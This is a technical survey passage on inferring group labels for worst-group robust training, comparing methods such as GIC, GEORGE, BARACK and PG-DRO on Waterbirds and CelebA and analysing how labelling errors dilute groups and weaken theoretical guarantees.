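Worst-off DRO closes 22% of the gap between ERM and full Group DRO on Waterbirds and 11% on CelebA. BARACK, with 32 annotations per group for training, closes 96% and 89% of the corresponding gaps in its own experiments. On Waterbirds, Worst-off DRO does no better than high-loss DRO, which uses no group labels. This is consistent with the concern that Worst-off DRO mostly assigns hard examples to the rare group.

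The comparison with BARACK is not quite fair, because Lokhande and colleagues' annotated sample of Waterbirds contained only 5 images from the minority group, compared with 32 in BARACK's. They also chose settings by overall accuracy first and minority accuracy second, which tends to discard models that trade some average accuracy for minority accuracy. But full Group DRO reached 83% and 80% under the same rule, so most of the shortfall comes from the missing labels. Worst-off DRO makes sense where predicting someone's group is unacceptable. For bird backgrounds or hospital equipment, the privacy argument does not apply, and predicting the group labels works much better.

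### Work of 2025 and 2026

SSA is still a standard baseline. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* includes it alongside GIC, which replaces most of the annotation with a second dataset. GIC trains its attribute classifier by comparing the training set with this second dataset, in which the groups occur in different proportions. If 95% of waterbirds are on water in one dataset and 50% in the other, the relation between background and class differs, while the relation between the bird and its class stays the same.

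Much recent work aims to avoid any annotation. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for the shortcuts a trained model has learned. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to break each image into concepts, then derives pseudo-labels for the spurious attribute from them. These methods again require guessing which concept is spurious, which a few annotations would show directly.

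The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that users of Group DRO often have to label groups by hand or use SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of what the model relied on.

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) still uses annotations but does not train a predictor. An expert picks the same number of examples for each value of the spurious attribute, spread evenly over the classes. A frozen network embeds these examples, and the average embedding for each value becomes its prototype. Every other image gets the value whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. The frozen network is CLIP for natural images and BiomedCLIP for medical ones.

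The annotated examples should be spread evenly over the classes. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for the bird (2 for waterbird, −2 for landbird) and one for the background (2 for water, −2 for land). If the annotated examples are balanced, the prototypes are (0, 2) for water and (0, −2) for land. A waterbird on land, at (2, −2), has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the land prototype and −0.71 to the water prototype. If the expert instead labelled random training images, most of the water photographs would show waterbirds and almost all the land photographs would show landbirds. The prototypes would then be near (1.4, 2) for water and (−1.9, −2) for land, and the same image would have a similarity of 0.02 to the land prototype and −0.17 to the water prototype. It would still get the right label, but a little noise in the embedding could change that. The rarest examples, which are the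 hardest to find, are therefore the most important ones to annotate.

To isolate the value of these labels, Nadir and colleagues fitted a logistic classifier to the frozen embeddings, once without weights and once with each example weighted by the inverse of its inferred group's size. With weighting, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.1% to 79.4% on Waterbirds and from 35.6% to 71.0% on a pneumothorax task from CheXpert. Their complete method, which also trains a small network on the embeddings to pull together images that differ only in the spurious attribute, reached 87.1% and 73.0%. Nearly all of the gain on CheXpert therefore came from the inferred labels and reweighting.

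On the skin-lesion dataset ISIC 2020, where rulers in the image are the spurious attribute, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 58.6% but lowered average accuracy from 98.2% to 74.8%. On CheXpert, the reported imbalance of 98% to 2% within each class comes from the predicted labels, so errors in the predictions would make that figure inaccurate.

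## Training the classifier on inferred groups

Once every training example has a pseudo group label, there are several ways to train the second network with the labels, and a wrong label does different harm in each. In the invented split of the waterbirds from the first section, for example, the inferred "on land" group contains 200 waterbirds, only 48 of which are really on land. The other 8 waterbirds on land are among the 913 inferred to be on water.

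### What a wrong label does in each method

Under Group DRO, an example with the wrong group label counts toward the wrong group's average loss. If the model's loss is 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on waterbirds on water, the inferred land group has an average loss of 0.56. A group with a loss of 0.6 would then get the most weight, even though the model does worst on waterbirds on land. Even when Group DRO concentrates on the inferred land group, 152 of its 200 birds have the usual background, so training on them reinforces the shortcut.

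Subsampling keeps the whole smallest inferred group and draws the same number of examples at random from each of the others. Upsampling repeats the examples of the small groups, or gives them more weight, until all groups count equally. Both aim to make the background uninformative about the class. If the 200 waterbirds inferred to be on land are the smallest inferred group, subsampling keeps them and 200 of the waterbirds inferred to be on water, about two of which are really on land. One waterbird in eight is then on land, instead of the one in two that correct group labels would give. In the original data, a water background is 19 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. If the method also misplaces 14% of the landbirds, the ratio is still about 7 after either subsampling or upsampling.

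With true group labels, subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA faces. Upsampling keeps every image, but the network trains on each of the 200 birds about 4.6 times as often as on each of the other waterbirds, so it may memorize those 200.

Selective Mixup blends pairs of training examples and their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

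where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The group labels determine the pairs. LISA, the version used in the experiments below, sometimes mixes two examples of the same class with different attributes, so the background changes while the class stays fixed. At other times it mixes two examples with the same attribute from different classes, so the class changes while the background stays fixed. In the invented split, about three quarters of the same-class pairs would consist of two waterbirds on water. Such a mixture teaches nothing about backgrounds, but its class label is still correct. A wrong label does more damage in the mixtures of two classes. Blending a waterbird on water, wrongly labelled "on land", with a landbird on land gives an image in which background and class change together.

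Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) pulls together the embeddings of examples with the same class but different attributes, and pushes apart the embeddings of examples with the same attribute but different classes. If a waterbird on water is mislabeled "on land", CnC pushes it away from landbirds on land, and the network can achieve this just by separating water from land.

Last-layer retraining assumes that an ERM network has learned features of the bird as well as the background, and that its final layer gives the background too much weight. It has four steps:

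1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last and compute the embeddings of a second set of examples.
3. Subsample that set so that every group has the same size.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the remaining embeddings, with a penalty on large weights.

DFR, the standard version of last-layer retraining, balances a small set using true group labels, so it needs no pseudo-labels. With inferred groups, labeling errors leave part of the correlation between class and background in place, so the new layer will still use the background. These errors can't damage the earlier layers, which are frozen.

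Because the network is frozen, the method also can't add features the network never learned. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), who propose a rival method in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, call this a central weakness of DFR. In their comparison, DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.0%, against 78.6% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it was only 68.5%, against 76.0% for Group DRO and 66.8% for ERM.

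### The same groups under four methods

GIC allows a controlled comparison, because its inferred groups can feed any of these methods. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train GIC's attribute classifier, a single layer on frozen embeddings, with the help of a comparison set whose groups have different proportions. It minimizes

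$$H(y,\hat a)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat a)\big).$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the predicted attribute $\hat a$ agrees with the class $y$ in the training set. The KL divergence measures how much the relation between attribute and class differs between the training and comparison sets, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. With two classes of equal size, the divergence is 0.49 if waterbirds make up 95% of the images marked "water" in the training set but 50% in the comparison set. The divergence is zero if $\hat a$ follows the bird instead of the background.

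The comparison set needs no group labels, and it doesn't need class labels either, because GIC can compare embeddings instead. Han and Zou used each benchmark's validation set for comparison. The table gives accuracies in percent for the version with class labels.

| Second stage | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 80.2 | 97.2 | 82.1 | 92.7 |
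| Subsampling | 83.5 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 91.1 |
| Upsampling | 84.1 | 91.4 | 87.2 | 88.5 |
| Selective Mixup | 86.3 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 91.9 |

With the same inferred groups, replacing Group DRO with Mixup raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA. With true group labels, Group DRO reached 89.9% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, so errors in the inferred groups lowered its worst-group accuracy by about 10 and 5 points. Mixup with true labels reached 89.2% and 89.3%, so the errors lowered its accuracy by 3 points on Waterbirds and had no effect on CelebA.

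Mixup's lead depends on where the groups come from. When Han and Zou took them from an ERM model, upsampling beat Mixup on both benchmarks, 83.8% to 82.1% on one and 81.5% to 80.6% on the other. Group DRO again performed worst.

Han and Zou state that GIC reduces to inferring groups from ERM when both datasets have the same group proportions. Blond men make up about 1% of CelebA's training set and about 1% of its validation set, yet GIC's groups beat ERM's by almost 9 points under Mixup. Han and Zou conclude that a subtle difference between the datasets is enough. The embedding may also have contributed, because they used an ImageNet network without further training on CelebA, and GEORGE's clusters also improved greatly on CelebA with a pretrained network.

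### Mistakes that resemble the attribute

When GIC makes errors, it gives images that look alike the same label even if people would label them differently, a pattern Han and Zou call semantic consistency. On CelebA, 91.7% of the mislabelled faces were women, typically with short hair, labelled as men, and 8.3% were men, typically with long hair, labelled as women. On Waterbirds, 71.3% of the errors were water backgrounds labelled as land, often because of branches or greenery, and 28.7% were land backgrounds with large blue areas labelled as water.

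These errors harm resampling because they put members of a large group into a small one. For example, short-haired blond women end up in the inferred "blond men" group, so balancing the groups gives blond women even more influence.

The same errors could be useful in Mixup, which here mixes images of blond women and blond men to break the link between blond hair and a feminine appearance. If the man has long hair, the mixed image may still contain features that the model associates with women. A short-haired woman mislabelled as a man provides a better contrast.

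Han and Zou support this explanation with example mixtures and suggest it may be why GIC with Mixup beat LISA with true labels. It did so only on CelebA, by 0.1 points, which is less than LISA's uncertainty of 1.1. LISA with true labels did better on Waterbirds, CivilComments and coloured digits. The results support the claim that Mixup is less sensitive to GIC's mistakes than Group DRO is, but they don't show that labels with these mistakes work better than true labels.

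### SSA's groups under contrastive training

The choice of training method matters less when the inferred groups are accurate. Nam and colleagues trained CnC on SSA's pseudo-labels instead of the ERM predictions CnC normally uses, and compared it with Group DRO trained on the same labels. SSA inferred these labels using the full group-labelled validation set. Worst-group accuracies are in percent.

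| Second stage | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | true | 89.2 ± 0.2 | 88.5 ± 1.2 |
| Group DRO | SSA | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 1.3 |
| Contrastive training | true | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 87.4 ± 0.9 |
| Contrastive training | SSA | 89.2 ± 0.2 | 87.6 ± 0.3 |

Using the inferred labels lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points, and neither method won on both datasets. SSA's groups therefore work with more than one method, but they are too accurate to show which method handles inaccurate groups better. CnC may handle them better. In the baselines of Han and Zou, CnC with its usual ERM-based groups reached 88.5% and 88.8%, while Group DRO on ERM-based groups reached 75.6% and 77.2%. The training settings may differ, so the gap could have other causes.

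### Soft group labels

Another option is to keep the predictor's uncertainty. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, point out that some Waterbirds photographs have both land and water in the background, so a single label misdescribes them. Their method, PG-DRO, gives each example a share $q_{ig}$ in every group, equal to the predicted probability of that group's attribute value, or zero if the group belongs to another class. It then minimizes

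$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i q_{ig}.$$

A waterbird on a shoreline might have a 60% probability of a land background and 40% of water. If its loss is 1.5, it adds 0.9 to the total loss of "waterbird on land" and counts as 0.6 of an example in that group. It adds the remaining 0.6 to the total loss of "waterbird on water" and counts as 0.4 of an example there. If every probability is 0 or 1, the first term is the ordinary Group DRO objective. The second term, which Group DRO can also use, gives small groups extra weight because their training loss predicts their test loss less reliably.

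With group labels for the full validation set, PG-DRO reached 91.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. Group DRO with all true labels reached 90.7% and 88.7%, and both differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty of Group DRO. With group labels for 5% of the validation set, PG-DRO reached 89.2% and 89.4%, compared with 87.1% and 86.7% for SSA. This gain may not come from the soft labels alone, because PG-DRO and SSA train different group predictors and the SSA figures come from the SSA paper. In a more direct comparison, Ghosal and Li report that PG-DRO outperformed Group DRO with every source of pseudo-labels they tried.

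Soft labels help only if the probabilities reflect how likely the predictor is to be wrong. A predictor that assigns 99% probability to its wrong labels produces nearly the same groups as hard labels. Small probabilities across many examples can also dilute a rare group. If each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water got a 5% chance of being on land, they would add the weight of about 53 birds to the waterbirds-on-land group, almost as much as the 56 birds that belong there.

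### Which methods tolerate bad groups

Recent experiments have degraded the groups deliberately. In Park and colleagues' method, SCER, the groups guide a penalty on the embeddings in addition to Group DRO. SCER averages the embeddings of each group. The difference between the averages for two backgrounds within one class gives a spurious direction, and the difference between two classes on the same background gives a core direction. The authors derive the worst-group error for an idealized case with normally distributed embeddings and almost no minority examples:

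$$E=\Phi\left(\tfrac12 s-\tfrac12 c\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and $s$ and $c$ measure how strongly the classifier uses the spurious and core directions. With $c=3$, lowering $s$ from 2 to 0 reduces the error from 31% to 7%. SCER adds $\lambda_{\text{spur}}s-\lambda_{\text{core}}c$ to the training loss, where the $\lambda$ values weight the two terms.

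They tested it on ColorMNIST, in which red or green ink is a shortcut for telling low digits from high ones. A quarter of the class labels are wrong by design, which limits a classifier that ignores colour to about 75% accuracy. The groups came from EIIL, which searches for a split that maximises the Group DRO loss. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Agreement with the true split | Group DRO | Group DRO with SCER's penalty |
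|---|---|---|
| over 95% | 68.2 ± 7.0 | 72.6 ± 5.5 |
| about 70% | 54.6 ± 5.9 | 65.1 ± 2.8 |

With worse groups, Group DRO lost 14 points and SCER lost 7.5. The uncertainties are large, the dataset is artificial, and the experiment doesn't report worst-group accuracy. Still, SCER's advantage has a plausible explanation. If the labelling errors are random, the average embedding of each inferred group is a mix of the true groups' averages. The difference between two of these mixed averages has the same direction as the true difference but is shorter. In the invented waterbird split, it would keep 23% of its length, so the penalty would be weaker but would still target the background. This argument does not cover GIC's mistakes, which are semantically consistent rather than random.

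*Project-Probe-Aggregate* gave a randomly chosen share of the training examples random group labels within their class. Worst-group accuracy stayed high while that share was below 10%. With two backgrounds, about half of the random labels would be correct by chance, so a 10% share means that about 5% of the labels are wrong. On Waterbirds, that would be enough to reduce the purity of the waterbirds-on-land group to 50%, with about 53 waterbirds on water mixed in with 53 real waterbirds on land.

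Other experiments from this period corrupt class labels, which also puts examples in the wrong group because each group belongs to one class. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that Group DRO performs worse with this noise and infers that SSA and GIC share the weakness. This applies to GIC only when the user trains with Group DRO, the option that gave GIC its worst results. The paper's method, POTER, compares each example with a reference distribution for its class, such as waterbirds on land. With 60% of the class labels in the minority groups corrupted, it reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA.

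*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights the examples that have no group label, using a small group-labelled set as the target, instead of giving them pseudo group labels. Corrupting up to 40% of the class labels in its held-out set lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, and almost all the mislabelled minority examples got a weight close to zero. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the small set. The experiment assumed that the group labels in that set were correct, so it did not test the effect of errors in them.

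### Tiny groups, early stopping and average accuracy

A group can be too small to train on even if its labels are perfect. Park and colleagues varied the strength of the colour shortcut in ColorMNIST, which changed the size of the smallest group among 30,000 training images. Every method except ERM used true group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Smallest group | ERM | Group DRO | Resampling | Selective Mixup | SCER |
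|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,002 | 30.9 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| 731 | 10.1 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| 138 | 8.5 | 38.7 | 45.4 | 10.2 | 56.0 |
| 0 (one group missing) | 9.7 | 44.1 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 59.6 |

Selective Mixup was as good as Group DRO until the smallest group shrank to 138 images, when it did hardly better than ERM. Mixup's advantage in the GIC experiments may therefore not carry over to very rare groups. The last row is relevant to clustering because a subclass that never gets its own cluster is effectively a missing group in the second stage. It isn't strictly comparable with the row above, because the other minority group in that test still had 3,000 images.

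One cause of such failures is memorization, which also held Group DRO back in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments until they used strong regularization or early stopping. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that Group DRO can end up as biased as ERM when the model memorizes its training data. The $C/\sqrt{\tilde n_g}$ term in PG-DRO also helps by adding more to the loss of smaller groups. With $C=1$, it adds 0.13 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.02 to that of a group of 3,498.

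Early stopping matters for every method in the GIC comparison, not just Group DRO. Han and Zou trained each method on the same groups with and without early stopping. Worst-group accuracies are in percent.

| Second stage | Waterbirds, no early stopping | Waterbirds, early stopping | CelebA, no early stopping | CelebA, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 77.1 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 82.1 |
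| Subsampling | 80.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 86.1 |
| Upsampling | 77.7 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 87.2 |
| Selective Mixup | 80.1 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 89.4 |

Without early stopping, Mixup is no better than subsampling on Waterbirds, although it still leads on CelebA. Early stopping used worst-group accuracy on a validation set with true group labels, so GIC's best results depend on group annotations even though it infers its groups without them.

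Average accuracy can show whether the second stage has changed the model. On Waterbirds, ERM averaged 97.3%, Group DRO with GIC's groups 97.2% and Group DRO with true labels 92.0%. The nearly unchanged average with GIC's groups suggests that the model kept much of its reliance on the shortcut. A lower average does not prove that the second stage worked, though. On CelebA, upsampling with GIC's groups had the lowest average, 88.5% compared with 94.9% for ERM, but its worst-group accuracy was still lower than that of Mixup, which averaged 91.9%.

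## How errors in the inferred groups limit worst-group accuracy

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 10 points with the groups Han and Zou inferred, and by 0.2 points with those Nam and colleagues inferred. Part of the difference arises because mixing majority examples into an inferred minority group lowers its average loss, so Group DRO gives the group too little weight. The drop in accuracy also depends on which examples are in the wrong group.

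### The dilution effect

Let $p$ be the purity of an inferred group, $e_{\text{min}}$ the model's error rate on the minority group it stands for, and $e_{\text{maj}}$ the error rate on the majority group that supplies the other members. If the grouping mistakes are unrelated to the model's own mistakes, the error rate of the inferred group is

$$\tilde e = p\,e_{\text{min}} + (1-p)\,e_{\text{maj}}.$$

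"Unrelated" means that, once we know an example's true group, its inferred group gives no further information about the model's loss on it. For example, the blond women whom a method mistakes for men are as hard to classify as other blond women, and the blond men it identifies correctly are as hard as the ones it misses.

Suppose a model misclassifies 60% of blond men and 5% of blond women. GEORGE's default cluster for blond men has a purity of 0.14, so if the rest of the cluster is blond women, its error rate would be 0.14 × 60% + 0.86 × 5% = 12.7%. With BiT embeddings, the purity is 0.93 and the error rate would be 56.2%. The default cluster would therefore get little weight under Group DRO.

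Even a low rate of random mistakes can severely dilute an inferred group. The next table assumes that a labeller gives each waterbird the wrong background with the same probability, and that the model again misclassifies 60% of the minority and 5% of the majority.

| Wrong background labels | Purity of "waterbirds on land" | Error rate of the inferred group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 84% | 51% |
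| 5% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 32% | 23% |
| 20% | 17% | 15% |

In a class with two groups, the purity of the inferred minority group falls to one half exactly when the rate of wrong labels equals the minority's share of the class. This share is 5% for waterbirds on land and 6% for blond men.

In BARACK, Sohoni and colleagues write the same relation in terms of the average loss. Applied to a class with two groups, where the minority's share is $s$, it is

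$$\tilde L = (1-a)\,L_{\text{min}} + a\,L_{\text{avg}}, \qquad a=\frac{1-p}{1-s}.$$

Here $\tilde L$ is the loss of the inferred group, $L_{\text{min}}$ the loss of the true minority group and $L_{\text{avg}}$ the average loss of the class. If $p=s$, then $a=1$ and the inferred group behaves like a random sample of the class. For GEORGE's default cluster of blond men, $a$ is 0.91, so Group DRO trains on a cluster that behaves more like a random sample of blond faces than like a group of blond men. With BiT embeddings, $a$ falls to 0.07.

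### What happens to the members a group misses

Low recall hurts worst-group accuracy when the missed members end up in a large group. The BiT cluster misses about 440 blond men, who make up less than 2% of the blond faces outside the cluster. With the same error rates as before, they raise the error rate of that group only from 5% to 6%, so Group DRO would not give them extra weight. They benefit only from what the network learns from the men in the cluster.

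That may be enough if the missing men are a random sample, because the same features would help the network classify both sets. It is less likely to be enough if they look different from the rest. The men whom GIC mislabelled as women typically had long hair, so training on short-haired men might do little to help the network classify them.

Recall can also be low because a method splits a group into several pure pieces, which is much less harmful. The group's loss is the size-weighted average of its pieces' losses, so it can't be higher than the loss on the worst piece. If Group DRO keeps every piece's loss low, the group's loss is low too. Small pieces have noisier losses, though, which is one reason GEORGE did worse with 100 clusters per class.

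The recall of the best-matching cluster doesn't distinguish between these cases. GEORGE's recall was 0.59 for skin lesions without a coloured patch and 0.68 for blond men with BiT embeddings. But most of the missing lesions were in other clusters made up almost entirely of lesions without a patch, so the low recall was less worrying for the lesions than for the blond men.

### Predicted and measured dilution

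In the GEORGE paper, Sohoni and colleagues measured the error of an ERM model on both the true groups and the clusters. The table below compares the measured error of the worst cluster with the formula's prediction, which assumes a 5% error rate on the majority examples. All figures except purity are error rates in percent.

| Clusters | Purity | True worst group | Worst cluster, predicted | Worst cluster, measured |
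|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 0.19 | 36.7 | 11.0 | 23.2 |
| CelebA, default | 0.14 | 59.7 | 12.7 | 43.3 |
| CelebA, BiT | 0.93 | 59.7 | 55.9 | 66.1 |

The comparison is rough because the purities come from the training set and the error rates from the test set, and the worst cluster may not be the one that best matches the weak group. Even so, the formula is far off for the default clusters. For the CelebA cluster to have an error rate of 43%, the model would have to misclassify about 40% of the blond women in it.

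GEORGE's default clustering groups faces by error, so it puts the blond women whom the model misclassifies in the same cluster as the blond men. The grouping mistakes are therefore closely related to the model's mistakes, which violates the formula's assumption. Group DRO gives this cluster more weight because its error rate is high, but about 86% of the faces in it are women. This may be why GEORGE gained so little on CelebA.

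The BiT cluster departs from the formula in the other direction, with a higher error rate than blond men as a whole. If the figures are accurate, the model misclassified about 71% of the blond men in the cluster and 36% of those outside it. The cluster would then contain the men who most need the extra weight, so its recall of 0.68 would matter less.

Impure clusters also make it harder to choose a good checkpoint, because GEORGE chooses by worst-cluster accuracy. When Sohoni and colleagues chose by true worst-group accuracy instead, GEORGE's test result rose from 76.2% to 83.8% on Waterbirds, from 95.7% to 96.3% on U-MNIST and from 53.7% to 54.9% on CelebA. Checkpoint choice accounts for about half of the 14.5-point shortfall from Group DRO with oracle labels on Waterbirds, but almost none of the shortfall on CelebA, where the clusters must have reduced accuracy during training.

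On Waterbirds, most of this loss was avoidable without any group labels. By default, Sohoni and colleagues weight the validation examples so that each group counts as much as it does in the training set. Without the weights, minority birds count for more, and GEORGE reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.3%. Purity depends on the mix of examples as well as on the clustering. GEORGE's cluster catches about 91% of the waterbirds on land and 21% of those on water, so in a set with equal numbers of both, its purity would be about 80% instead of 19%.

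### GEORGE's guarantee

GEORGE's Theorem 1 avoids dilution by replacing cluster assignments with weights. If two subclasses overlap in the embedding space, no algorithm can recover every example's subclass, however much data it has. It can still estimate each subclass's average loss. Every example in the class counts toward subclass $c$ with the weight

$$w(x,c)=\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid y)},$$

which is the density of subclass $c$ at point $x$ divided by the density of the whole class there. Averaging the weighted losses over the class gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on $c$.

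For example, suppose a rare subclass makes up 6% of its class, and at some point its density is 0.8 while the common subclass has a density of 0.1. The class density there is 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 0.142. An example at this point gets a weight of 5.6 for the rare subclass and 0.7 for the common one. It has a 66% probability of belonging to the common subclass, but it still counts heavily toward the rare one.

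The theorem concerns excess risk, meaning how much higher the model's worst-subclass loss is than the lowest value that any model of the same kind could reach. With $n$ training examples, the excess risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as with true subclass labels. The theorem assumes that:

1. Each subclass has a Gaussian distribution in some feature space, and no two subclasses have the same one.
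2. The user has access to that feature space.
3. The user estimates the distributions with a particular algorithm for learning Gaussian mixtures, which needs the correct number of subclasses.
4. The loss and the model change smoothly, and the model's parameters are bounded.

GEORGE, as Sohoni and colleagues ran it, doesn't meet these conditions. It assigns every example to one cluster, estimates the number of clusters from the silhouette score, and uses whatever embedding the first network learned. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the distributions closely enough is a strong requirement and hard to ensure in practice.

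The size of the constants supports this. The mixture algorithm needs on the order of $kd^2/\epsilon^2$ examples to learn $k$ Gaussians in $d$ dimensions to within an error of $\epsilon$. For two subclasses and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 800 examples in two dimensions and over 800 million in the 2,048 dimensions of a BiT embedding, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The proof also multiplies the estimation error by three divided by the rarest subclass's share of the data. The 8s are 0.54% of U-MNIST, so the multiplier is about 560, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the estimated distributions are accurate to within 0.2%.

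The theorem is best read as an argument for soft weights. It does not bound the damage from the hard, impure clusters that GEORGE uses.

### ProME's guarantee

*ProME* splits the training set into two halves and penalizes differences in loss between them. Its bound starts with a statement about any $K$ inferred groups, or environments:

$$\text{worst environment loss}\ \le\ \bar R+\sqrt{(K-1)\,V},$$

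where $\bar R$ is the average of the environments' losses and $V$ is their variance. With two environments the two sides are equal. Losses of 0.1 and 0.3 have an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, and 0.2 + 0.1 is 0.3. ProME's training objective contains both the average and the variance, so lowering it tends to lower the worst environment's loss.

To say anything about the true groups, the paper needs an alignment condition based on total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If every true group is within a distance $\rho$ of some environment, and the loss never exceeds $B$, then

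$$\text{worst true-group loss}\ \le\ \bar R+\sqrt{(K-1)\,V}+B\rho.$$

The ProME researchers did not estimate $\rho$, but the group sizes give a lower limit. The event that an image shows a waterbird on land has probability 1 within that group, and its probability in an environment is the share of waterbirds on land there. So $\rho$ is at least one minus the group's share of its best-matching environment. A median split of Waterbirds puts about 2,400 images in each half. Even if all 56 waterbirds on land fall in the same half, they make up 2.3% of it, and $\rho$ is at least 0.977. The guaranteed worst-group accuracy is then at most 2.3%, even for a model that makes no mistakes on either half.

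A better split into two environments couldn't solve this problem. Waterbirds has four groups that don't overlap, so at least two of them must share a best-matching environment, and at least one of those two makes up at most half of it. That puts $\rho$ at 0.5 or more, so the bound cannot guarantee a worst-group accuracy above 50%. The bound could be useful only with at least as many environments as groups. It also covers only the network before ProME refits the last layer on group-labelled data.

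### BARACK's guarantee

BARACK's Theorem 1 makes no assumption about the shape of the data distribution, although it does need a bounded, smooth loss. It assumes that the group predictor's error rate is at most $r$ on every group. Let $q$ be the rarest group's share of the data and $n$ the number of training examples. With high probability, the excess worst-group risk is at most of order

$$\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}},$$

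again apart from logarithmic factors. The second term is the ordinary cost of having few examples. Since $qn$ is the size of the rarest group, it is about 0.03 for the 1,387 blond men in CelebA and 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land.

The first term comes from the grouping errors, in three steps:

1. At most a share $r$ of the other examples can enter the inferred rare group, while at least $q(1-r)$ of the data belongs there and the predictor places it correctly. The impure share of the inferred group is therefore at most $\frac{r}{q(1-r)}$, or 1 if this ratio is larger.
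2. If no loss exceeds $B$, the average loss of an inferred group differs from that of the true group by at most $3B$ times the bound on the impure share.
3. If every group's loss is off by at most $\delta$, the model that minimizes the wrong worst-group loss is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best model.

Together, these steps limit the excess to $6B$ times the bound on the impure share. No model's loss can exceed $B$, so this limit is informative only if $\frac{r}{q(1-r)}$ is below one sixth.

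For CelebA, $q$ is 0.0085, so the predictor would have to misplace fewer than about 0.14% of the members of each group. With 32 annotated training examples per group, BARACK's predictor has $r=0.14$, a hundred times that limit. Because $r/q$ is about 17, the bound allows any result, including a model that misclassifies every blond man. In the experiment, Sohoni and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 89.3% with oracle labels.

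The proof is so pessimistic partly because it ignores the class label. It allows 14% of all other faces in CelebA, more than 22,000, to be placed in the inferred group of blond men. But BARACK's predictor can't put a face in a group from the wrong class, so the only faces it can wrongly place there are blond women, and at most 14% of them. That is about 3,200 women, compared with at least 1,190 correctly placed men. If the error rates are the same on the training set, the group's purity is at least 27%. The same calculation gives at least 36% for both minority groups in Waterbirds.

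### Why BARACK works anyway

The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of the group predictor and the final model on BARACK's four benchmarks, each with 32 annotated training examples per group.

| Benchmark | Group predictor | $r/q$ | ERM | BARACK | Group DRO, oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.5 | 7 | 60.6 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| U-MNIST | 87.7 | 23 | 93.4 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
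| CelebA | 85.9 | 17 | 39.7 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| U-CIFAR10 | 67.9 | 57 | 88.4 | 94.5 | 97.0 |

Across datasets, group-prediction accuracy is a poor predictor of how much the errors lower worst-group accuracy. On U-CIFAR10, the predictor misses almost a third of the airplanes, but the final model is only 2.5 points below the oracle. On CelebA, the predictor is much more accurate, yet the final model is 5.5 points below.

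Within a single dataset, improving the predictor helps only up to a point. On U-CIFAR10, the semi-supervised predictor with eight annotations per group was far more accurate on its worst group than the basic one with 32 (83.7% vs. 67.9%), but the final models performed about equally well (94.0% vs. 94.5%). The runs with more annotations also had a larger validation set.

Sohoni and colleagues suggest that BARACK does well because its mistakes are close to random. Their Corollary 3 assumes that, within each true group, the group prediction is independent of the final model's loss, which is the same assumption as in the dilution formula. Every inferred group's loss is then a mixture of its true group's loss and the average loss. If the mixing share $a$ is the same for all groups, Group DRO minimizes

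$$(1-a)\times\text{worst-group loss}+a\times\text{average loss}.$$

Apart from sampling noise, the resulting model is at least as good as the ERM model on the worst group. If its worst-group loss were higher, the ERM model would do better on both terms, since it also has the lowest possible average loss, and Group DRO would have chosen it instead.

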